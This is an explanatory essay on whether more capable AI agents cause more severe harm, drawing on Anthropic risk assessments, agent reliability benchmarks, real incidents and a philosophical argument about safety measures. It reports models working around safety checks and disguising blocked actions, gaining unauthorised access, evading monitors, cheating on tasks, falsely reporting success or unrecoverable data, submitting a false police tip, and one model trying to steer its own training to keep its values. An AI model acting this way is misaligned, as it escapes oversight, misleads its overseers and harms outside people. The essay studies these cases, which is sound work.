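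Anthropic also assessed a risk that cannot be measured from past incidents. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers actions by a model inside a powerful organisation that could make a much larger disaster more likely later, such as altering safety research results or inserting a hidden weakness into important code. It excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. To contribute to such a disaster, the model must attempt a harmful action and succeed. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, while greater capability and looser supervision make them more likely to succeed.

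Anthropic judged this risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It was cautious partly because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases, so the good record of older models was weaker evidence about the new one. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors made this model a significant danger, but thought the same standard would be inadequate for much more capable models.

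The judgement also depends on how good the tests are. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have detected any consistent wrong aim in the model. The 24-hour review missed rare, severe behaviour, but an aim that influences everything a model does should be easier to find than an occasional reckless act.

### Weak access controls or failed alignment?

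Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the agent-reliability study that cites the Replit case, objects that such incidents show weak access controls rather than failed alignment. Several incidents fit this description, since a model without permission to end other users' jobs or publish files could not end those jobs or leak those files by mistake.

But some of the incidents happened because the model worked around controls. In one case, an automated check blocked a command that would have given a program more permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise what it was doing. The controls were not weak, since a further check prevented the harm, but the model still did something it appeared to recognise as forbidden.

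Tighter controls may prompt the model to try to get around them more often. Anthropic found that it made such attempts most often when it lacked the access it needed for its task, or when a fault stopped it from finishing. The controls would still limit the damage from failed attempts, but a model that is good at hacking will get past some controls that would stop a weaker one.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real production systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the news site Forkast, a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents spread over six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic says the models had been through safety training but lacked the monitoring and filters it puts on released models, and that none of them deliberately tried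 to escape the test.

The count later rose to four, and Anthropic found no others as severe in a much wider search. In all four cases, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is essentially Kapoor's position. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is mistaken about the facts, and a working barrier would have made the mistake harmless.

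Anthropic then revised that explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which blames a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, which means favouring a conclusion because it is convenient. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in some circumstances. It also describes an incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection could not explain its actions, although narrower access might have prevented them.

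Kapoor's objection is therefore right about how to limit the harm, but it doesn't fully explain the cause. Making harmful attempts ten times rarer helps as much as having controls let through a tenth as many. Controls also stop honest mistakes and some misuse, but alignment becomes more important as models get better at defeating them.

### What happened to the claim

Anthropic's later assessments gradually separated the two halves of the claim. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1.

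| 2026 | Model | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Best aligned so far; risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| By June | Opus 4.8 | Similar to Mythos Preview, still the best-aligned model |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Slightly behind Mythos Preview in tests of behaviour; risk very low |
| June | Sonnet 5 | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
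| July | Opus 5 | Not more capable than Fable 5; no new concerning alignment properties |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5; risk low |

When it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic still called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model. With Mythos 5, the best-aligned model was no longer also the riskiest. Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic ranked it slightly behind on alignment, about level with Opus 4.8, and said it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. A model that is more capable and slightly less aligned might be riskier for both reasons, so the mountain-guide analogy isn't needed to explain this case. In September, Mythos 5.1 likewise scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour.

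Capability and risk remained linked in Sonnet 5, which Anthropic described as the most capable Sonnet model and as riskier than earlier ones, though still very low in risk. By contrast, Anthropic did not consider Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties.

These ratings are too coarse to show how much the risk changed, since the risk increased with Mythos Preview but stayed within "very low". The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment.

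Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August. It did so because of the cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic later said had increased its uncertainty, even though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The change is therefore weak evidence that greater capability had made the models more harmful.

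Mythos 5.1 provides better evidence on whether more capable models are harder to oversee. On LinuxArena, a test that includes completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing, it did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had since put a stronger model in its main monitor. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor in up to 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new one in 13.9% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it, so better monitoring cancelled the gain only when the model used extended reasoning.

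Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, in internal use, worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, always to finish a user's task. N8 Programs described a case in which the later Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. Anthropic had explained Mythos Preview's incidents as shortcuts to finishing a user's task, and that explanation does not cover the Fable 5.2 case.

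Anthropic can also reduce risk by limiting who uses a model. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Withholding a model protects outside users, but the few dozen significant incidents with Mythos Preview all happened inside Anthropic. There were no reports of serious incidents from small-scale use by outside partners.

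## What tests and incidents show about AI agents

Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos Preview acted destructively but not how much damage each action did. Most tests of AI agents likewise measure how often an agent fails, and some also sort the failures by type, but few grade the harm. Reports of real incidents describe the damage but rarely give the number of similar tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

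### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents on two sets of tasks. The agents were built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or injected faults into about a fifth of the tool calls.

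Their reliability score is the average of three others:

- Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts, the score for outcomes is (2q − 1)². That is 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Five failures out of five also score 1.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between the two, so an agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task.
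- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under faults or rewording divided by its normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Averaging the five least accurate and the five most accurate agents gives this comparison:

| | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
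|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tasks with a rule violation | 15% | 3% |
| Average severity of violations (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, but the raw scores overstate the difference. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the weaker agents were close to the maximum for it, so that part had little room to improve. It is fairer to compare how far each group falls short of a perfect score. The better group's failure rate is about two-thirds lower (23% against 67%), while its shortfall in reliability is 44% lower (0.15 against 0.27).

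About 70% of the gain in reliability comes from predictability. Consistency hardly improves, and small models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from one attempt to the next. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

None of these three scores measures harm. For example, an agent that issues the same wrong refund every time would score as perfectly consistent. Predictability could reduce harm indirectly, because people could check the tasks on which an agent reports low confidence. This would not help much in customer service at present, because on τ-bench most agents' confidence distinguished their successes from their failures no better than chance. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

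In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that accuracy describes how often agents fail and reliability describes how they fail. They accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy became high enough, which they put at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability within three years, but they doubt this will happen because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Even at 99.999% accuracy, an agent that carries out a million tasks fails ten times, and the total harm depends on how much damage each failure does.

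### The same question sixteen times

An agent that nearly always succeeds on a single try may still fail often when it has to succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate its chance of getting all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

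If a model's errors were independent, its chance of 16 correct answers would be its single-try accuracy to the 16th power. The actual figures are higher:

| Model | Single try | 16 in a row if errors were independent | 16 in a row, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
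| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Models do better than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors cluster on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong once, there is about a 95% chance that it will also get it wrong on three more tries. For the other 17 models, this chance is between 52% and 71%, with no clear link to how good the model is. This consistency fits the hot-mess study's finding that failures are less random on short tasks. It also makes asking again less useful, since the model often repeats its first mistake.

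A consistent error on one version of a question is a poor predictor of errors on the others. Among the 12 best models, most of the four-version groups with any errors had them on only one version. A company that tests an agent on one version of a task could therefore miss a consistent failure on another version that looks almost the same.

The exam contains only questions that at least three of four people had solved and that one of several older models had answered wrong, so models score lower on it than they would on a random set of easy questions. The five best models still got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while people got 91% right on the original version of each question.

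Kelly and colleagues measured how often models failed, not how severe the failures were. The models had no tools, and errors such as miscounting coffee mugs were harmless. The scoring also counted refusals as failures. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers, which lowered its score for 16 successes in a row from 67.4% to 63.0%. In real use, a refusal is a nuisance, but someone may act on a confident wrong answer, so ranking models by failure rate can give a different order from ranking them by harm.

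### Missing steps and wrong steps

Tests that sort failures by type come a little closer to measuring severity. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 580 simulated scenarios in areas such as email, finance and customer service. In almost a third of them, the tools returned output with problems, such as incomplete data or a planted instruction. An agent passed only if its answer and its sequence of tool calls were both correct. The best combination of model and software passed 74.8% of the time.

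In the stronger models, 52% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a required tool call. The weaker models more often chose the wrong tool or kept repeating a failed call, and these two mistakes made up as much as 58% of their failures.

Whether an omission is milder than a wrong action depends on which step is missing. An agent that fails to send a refund leaves a customer waiting, while one that creates a meeting without checking for conflicts has acted without a safeguard. Naik and colleagues did not grade the consequences of failures, so their results cannot show which agents' failures would do more damage. They did test software that inspected each tool call before it ran, looking for missing information, skipped steps and pointless calls. It recovered 19.9% of the failures and raised false alarms in 0.5% of cases.

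Examples from a simulated computer shop suggest one way failures could become more severe as agents become more capable. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks. Even the best model failed about 40% of them. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and making plans. One of them, Nova 1 Pro, had to find customers in the gold loyalty tier and searched for a customer with the ID "gold". Stronger models used the tools well but failed at common sense. A customer asked GPT-5 for advice on a graphics card and added that her name "under my account should be set to Sarah Kim". She was identifying herself, but GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name on the account.

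Nova's search could only return no results, while acting on GPT-5's misreading would change a customer's record. A model that can't use its tools rarely gets far enough to change something by mistake. But Ritchie and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of failure and did not count how often each model made a harmful change.

A model can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed 22 models that had each tried 108 tasks three times. The three attempts had mixed results in 22.5% of model-task pairs. All three failed in 65% of pairs and all three succeeded in 12.5%.

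Within the mixed group, successful attempts stayed closer than failed ones to the tools that most successful attempts at the same task had used. After one unusual tool call, the next was 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that small random departures build up and cause the failure. Mistakes may also cause some of the departures, because an agent may need unusual tools to recover. Successful and failed attempts differed clearly only after three-quarters of the work, which fits either explanation.

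Lee estimates that restarting the third of attempts that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This would be an easy improvement for research or writing, but it could be risky for an agent working on live systems. A restart does not undo earlier emails, payments or deletions, and the new attempt might repeat them.

Failures that look like wrong aims also vary among models of similar skill. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although their single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam are almost identical (97.3% and 96.8%). Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. These are rates too, so a run with trivial cheating counts as much as one in which the agent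 deceives someone about something important.

### Severity once something has gone wrong

The Princeton study is one of the few to score severity separately from frequency. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or cancelling a booking without the customer's request, and to rate the severity of each violation from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues converted the ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They then averaged the weight of the worst violation in each task, counting only tasks with violations. This average corresponds to s in the expected-harm formula, measured on a crude scale.

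Across the 15 agents, the more accurate ones broke rules much less often, with a correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and violation rate. The severity of violations showed no clear trend. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28, which would mean that more accurate agents committed slightly milder violations, but with only 15 agents the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.27. Severity also differed greatly between agents of similar accuracy: two agents with accuracies of 79% and 80% had average severities of 0.53 and 0.12.

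On this evidence, more capable agents do less total harm when the tasks stay the same. Expected harm per task, which is an agent's violation rate multiplied by its average severity, is about 0.016 for the five most accurate agents and 0.098 for the five least accurate. The more accurate group would have to do about six times as many tasks to cause as much harm.

The scale could hide a rise in severity, though. The highest weight is only four times the lowest, so a deleted company database would count the same as four trivial slips. The averages for the best agents also rest on few cases. Five attempts at 191 tasks make 955 runs, and an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of them commits about ten violations. One or two disasters among the next hundred violations could change the conclusion about how severe these agents' failures are.

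*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed: most are benign and a few are catastrophic. This is plausible, since one agent may handle both restaurant bookings and payroll. Testing it would require measuring losses in money or hours, because a scale whose highest value is only four times its lowest cannot show a heavy tail.

A second kind of severity test counts effects that nobody can undo. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine phone and web apps and planted up to four everyday hazards around each:

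- a message from someone other than the user, asking the agent to change the task
- a request hidden in a record, to do something unrelated
- a suggestion to make changes in an app the task did not involve
- an error message that did not reveal whether an action, such as a payment, had gone through

The instruction and the correct result stayed the same, so any extra failures came from the hazards. With all four hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0%.

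Lia and Dipta stress that the strongest models lost the most. That is true in percentage points, but these models also had more to lose:

| | Five weakest models | Five strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Success without hazards | 44% | 93% |
| Success with all four hazards | 20% | 46% |
| Share of successes lost to all four | 56% | 50% |
| Share of successes lost to the unauthorised message alone | about 28% | about 56% |
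| Failed runs reported as successes, without hazards | 95% | 67% |
| Failed runs reported as successes, with all four hazards | 93% | 85% |

The strongest models lost a slightly smaller share of their successes than the weakest, and they still completed more than twice as many tasks. The exception was the unauthorised message, which made the strongest models lose about twice as large a share as the weakest. In one task, for example, the user had chosen a new password and a contact emailed to suggest a different one. Stronger agents read more of the user's messages. Such thoroughness usually helps, but here it made them more likely to come across these requests.

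The agents followed the unauthorised messages about as often when money or passwords were involved as when the change was easy to reverse. A person who is unsure whether a request is genuine might let a small change to a shopping list pass but will usually check before sending money, which helps prevent the more severe failures.

False reports of success can also make a failure worse by delaying its discovery. Without hazards, the strongest models admitted failure more often than the weakest when they failed, but the hazards removed most of that advantage. The strongest models still gave fewer false reports because they failed less often. With all four hazards, they failed and claimed success in about 46% of runs, compared with about 75% for the weakest.

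Lia and Dipta recorded whether harmful effects occurred but not how large they were. They also built the hazards themselves, and small choices affected the results. A hidden request reduced the number of successes by 3.6% when it was in an email and by 24.3% when it was in a text message. The results are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

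No test described so far shows that failures become more severe with capability when the task and the access stay the same. The Princeton scores show no clear trend. On the disguised harmful tasks of Ma and colleagues, severity was nearly equal for small and large models once refusals were excluded. The vending-machine simulation in which an early version of Mythos Preview threatened a competitor comes closest to a counterexample, but it covers only one model in one game.

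But these tests can't measure two of the main ways in which capability might raise severity. They give every model the same tools and tasks, whereas in real use owners may trust more capable models with more powerful tools and more important tasks. Only incidents in real use can reveal whether that trust leads to more damage.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Afterwards the agent told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

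The agent was weak by the standards of 2026, but permission to write to the live database was enough for it to delete the data. Lemkin got the data back because he tried the rollback feature even though the agent had said it wouldn't work. If he had believed that false report, he would have lost the whole database.

A more capable agent might not have deleted the database, since stronger agents are better at following instructions. If it had, the loss would have been no worse, because the original deletion was already complete.

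Rabanser and colleagues think that tests before release could have revealed the weakness, either by grading the severity of errors or by checking whether a ban on deletion still held after someone reworded the instructions. They may be judging with hindsight, because even a long test can miss a rare failure, as the 3/n rule shows. A test that concentrated on situations where an agent is more likely to delete things could do better, but the test's developers would have to think of those situations first.

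### Small purchases and bad advice

Other early incidents also involved fairly weak systems. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without first asking the user to confirm, which it was supposed to do. The loss was small because the order was small, but the user might have lost thousands of dollars if Operator had skipped the same step while booking a holiday.

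An AI system can cause a loss without taking any action, just by giving wrong information. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could travel to a family funeral and claim a discount afterwards. He bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages. A New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law. In both cases people relied on the answers because an official organisation had published them, so the mistakes could do harm without the chatbots being any more capable.

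### False tips and real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

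The case that attracted the most attention involved one of Anthropic's smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5. In July, it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently misled no one. The police still called it unacceptable that they didn't hear about the incident for about two months.

In this incident, access mattered more than capability. Haiku 4.5 was far less capable than Anthropic's leading models at the time, but it was connected to the real internet and had access to a form that anyone could fill in. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and the harm would have been the same whichever model had written it.

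A more capable model could still make such a failure worse, because its false tip might be detailed and convincing enough to get past the filter and hold a detective's attention. But it might also be more likely to realise that the website was real, and to stop. The incident doesn't show which effect would be larger, and no one has put a stronger model in the same situation many times and compared the results.

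Anthropic's other cases are better evidence that capability can increase harm, because working around a restriction takes more skill than filling in a public form. But as with Mythos Preview's incidents, Anthropic did not compare the damage across models.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on more than how safe the agents are. It is roughly

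reported incidents = N × p × d

where N is the number of tasks, p is the failure rate, and d is the share of failures that someone notices and makes public. A rise in any one of these can hide a fall in the others.

Suppose agents carry out 1 million tasks in one year and cause a serious problem in one out of 10,000. That makes 100 problems, and if 10% are reported, there are 10 reports. The next year agents carry out 10 million tasks, the rate falls to one in 50,000, and better monitoring raises the share reported to 30%. That makes 200 problems and 60 reports. Reports have risen sixfold and problems have doubled, even though each task is one-fifth as likely to cause a serious problem.

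Most incident reports include neither N nor d. Nobody has published how many sessions Replit's agent completed without deleting anything, so the deletion could reflect a common fault or a very rare one. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations is more useful because it gives the total number of runs, though it covers only one kind of evaluation at one company.

Reporting is also uneven. A company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Outsiders notice a deleted database at once but may never notice that an agent quietly skipped a check or reported work it had not done. The Philadelphia case took about two months to come to light, even though the tip went straight to the police.

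Severity is even harder to estimate from such reports, because severe cases get the most attention. Suppose two agents each fail 1,000 times. The first causes 10 losses of $10,000 and 990 of $10, and the second causes 100 losses of $10,000 and 900 of $10. If newspapers cover only losses of at least $10,000, the average reported loss is $10,000 for both agents, even though the second one's failures are about nine times as costly on average ($1,009, compared with about $110).

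People also give stronger models wider access, which biases the record against them, since their failures would tend to do more damage even if the models were no worse at any given task. The way small models are used can bias the record against them too. Because they are cheap, companies may run them in large numbers on work that nobody watches closely, and one with internet access can then cause an embarrassing incident.

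Incident reports would be much more informative if they included the model, the agent's permissions, whether anyone could reverse the effect, how much money or time was lost, and how many similar tasks ended without trouble. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could compare strong and weak models that had the same permissions, which would show how capability changes severity. They could also compare the same model before and after its owners widened its access, which would show how much of the harm comes from trusting it with more.

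## Can safety measures make the first serious failure worse?

Tighter permissions and better monitoring would have reduced the harm from most of the incidents described so far. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can also increase harm, because a measure that keeps an AI system from failing now may only postpone the failure until the system is powerful enough to do much more damage. They accept that AI could threaten humanity, and their argument starts from that assumption.

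### The doomed rock climber

A rock climber has started up a cliff, and an onlooker is certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her. The onlooker should therefore refuse her the chalk.

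Cappelen and colleagues turn this into an argument about AI with four premises:

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will happen at some point.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: people should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they add safety measures than if they don't.
4. Common decency: people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

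If all four premises are true, people shouldn't add the safety measures. The second and third premises are about expectations, so the argument allows for some luck. The climber might land on pillows or on spikes, but a higher fall is still worse on average.

"Failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so no AI incident described so far would count. An early failure, though preferable according to the argument, would still be a terrible disaster. The definition also fits the climber badly, because her "failure" is a fatal fall, which is no worse for her from higher up. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument doesn't work for heights that are already fatal, but they think the damage from AI may have no such maximum.

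They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, since neither makes the danger grow. They accept that maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and worse crashes, but think air travel is worth it. In Boeing's figures, the average fatal accident has not become deadlier as aircraft have got larger.

### What delay does to expected damage

Suppose a failure would do 1 unit of damage in the first year and 20% more in each later year. A safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 25%. If q is the yearly chance and g the growth in damage, the chance that the first failure comes in year t is q(1 − q)^(t − 1), and the damage is then (1 + g)^(t − 1). Multiplying the two and adding up all the years gives an expected damage at the first failure of

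E = q / (1 − (1 + g)(1 − q))

The expected damage is 0.5/(1 − 0.6) = 1.25 without the measure and 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5 with it. Consistent with the argument, the measure delays the first failure from year 2 to year 4 on average and doubles the expected damage.

The result changes if failures can recur or if the period is limited:

| Failures counted | Period | Expected damage without the measure | With the measure |
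|---|---|---|---|
| First only | No limit | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| First only | 10 years | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| First only | 5 years | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| All | 5 years | 3.72 | 1.86 |
| All | 10 years | 12.98 | 6.49 |

If every failure counts, the measure halves expected total damage over any period, because it halves the chance of failure in each year. If only the first failure counts, the measure lowers expected damage over periods of up to six years but raises it over periods of seven years or more. The chance of going five years without a failure is 24% with the measure and 3% without it.

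If failures recur, the third premise is still true in this example, since the first failure comes when the system is more powerful, but the second premise is false, because the world is better off. The damage from the first failure reliably indicates total harm only if that failure is also the last, either because no one survives it or because people give up the technology.

If a failure kills everyone, a later one could hardly be worse. If the damage is 1 whenever the failure comes, expected damage over five years is 0.97 without the measure and 0.76 with it. With no time limit, it is 1 in both cases, but the measure delays the failure by two years on average. Delay would then do harm only if the later failure were worse than extinction, such as endless torture, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as a possibility.

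The argument is more plausible if an early failure would be survivable and make people stop, while a later one would not be survivable. The onlooker's refusal makes sense for the same reason, since a climber who only breaks some bones survives and goes home.

The formula also gives a strange result when q is small. If damage grows by 20% a year forever, expected damage at the first failure is infinite whenever the yearly chance of failure is above zero but no more than about 17%. A system with a 10% yearly chance of failure would then look infinitely worse than one with a 50% chance. Real damage has some limit, so the extra damage from delaying the first failure must level off.

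### Is a serious failure certain?

Cappelen and colleagues call the denial of the first premise optimism. Optimists need safety to improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer is not enough, because even a low risk eventually leads to failure if it stays constant. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years.

That is possible in principle. If the yearly chance of failure in the example starts at 25% and halves every year, the system has about a 58% chance of never failing. Expected damage is then about 0.5 with no time limit, well below the 1.25 without any safety measure.

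Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep improving like this:

- Bottlenecks: safety depends on fallible people, regulations, code and off switches, which limits how reliable it can become.
- The perfection barrier: each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, just as the centre of a bullseye is harder to hit than the bullseye. Damage takes no such precision.
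- A fluctuating balance: AI could help improve safety, but its power to do harm would grow too. Even if the two were evenly matched, harm would sometimes get ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

Several safety checks together can be more reliable than any one of them, but they may all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) warns that different safety techniques may share weaknesses. For example, many rely on people or AI systems to judge a model's work, and all those techniques would work less well if judging the work were not much easier than doing it.

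The fluctuation argument works if safety and danger are evenly matched. If safety starts five steps ahead and its lead is equally likely to grow or shrink by one step each year, the lead is certain to disappear eventually. If the lead instead grows 60% of the time, the chance that it ever disappears is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%. A steady advantage therefore makes a temporary imbalance unlikely in this model, although Cappelen and colleagues think such an imbalance would bring disaster even if safety were generally stronger. No one knows which case is closer to the truth for AI.

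*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: AI stops improving for scientific reasons, people ban more powerful AI, powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable AI that has such a goal. Two of the three philosophers later made a weaker claim. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objected that *AI Survival Stories* had not shown that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying each other.

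In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their points make successful alignment less likely but do not prove that it will fail. They add that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, while humans and a much stronger AI may not. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which even small yearly risks add up.

When failure is not certain, a safety measure that doubles the damage of a failure still lowers expected harm if it more than halves the chance of ever having one.

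### Do safety measures lead to more powerful systems?

The third premise resembles the idea that brakes let drivers go faster. *AI Survival Stories* argues that as long as AI systems stay safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. Safety work can also make a product easier to sell. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began as alignment research and helped make chatbots useful.

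Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, made a related argument in 2026 to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines could increase the total coal burned because people used the engines more. If alignment research makes each powerful system less risky, companies may build and deploy so many more of them that total risk rises. Casper would stop research on making superhuman systems do what their creators want, even though he supports a pause in AI development.

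This version of the argument holds even if failure is neither certain nor more severe. If safety research halves the risk per system, total risk rises once companies deploy more than twice as many systems as they otherwise would have. Casper finds this plausible but gives no measurements. Companies are also expanding AI for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety, and safety research isn't responsible for growth that would have happened anyway. A commenter on an online summary of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues likewise wrote that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising alignment methods.

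The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that easier alignment would also make AI systems more useful to malicious actors. Kirk-Giannini, whose alignment proposal was Yum's main example, shared many of these concerns, but pointed out that the proposal was meant only to reduce the chance of humans losing control of AI and explicitly excluded misuse.

Some safety measures keep a system from becoming more powerful. Another reader objected that Cappelen and colleagues had overlooked pausing, which some of the best-known AI safety advocates want most. In the climber analogy, pausing would mean persuading her to come down. Casper also exempts research that removes dangerous abilities from a model, because it makes the model weaker.

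Whether a slowdown reduces risk depends on what people do with the extra time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI's advance to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If developers slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months at each level, and each month carries some risk.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses that risk as a monthly hazard, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI in a given month if they have not done so already. A hazard of 0.01 over 12 months adds up to 0.12, so the probability of losing control in that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. A slowdown that stretches those 12 months to 24 is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge cuts the hazard below 0.005. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

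This model treats loss of control as equally bad whenever it happens, so only its probability matters. A longer period adds risk even if the system becomes no more powerful. This is separate from the concern that a later failure could be worse, like a climber's fall from higher up.

### Is the first failure the one that matters?

Holists, as Cappelen and colleagues call them, accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but deny that this makes the world worse. Holism therefore conflicts with the second premise, although the paper presents it as an objection to the third.

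The paper's example shows why the distinction matters. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right because the total death toll falls from 432,000 to 430,000, even though the first attack then kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000.

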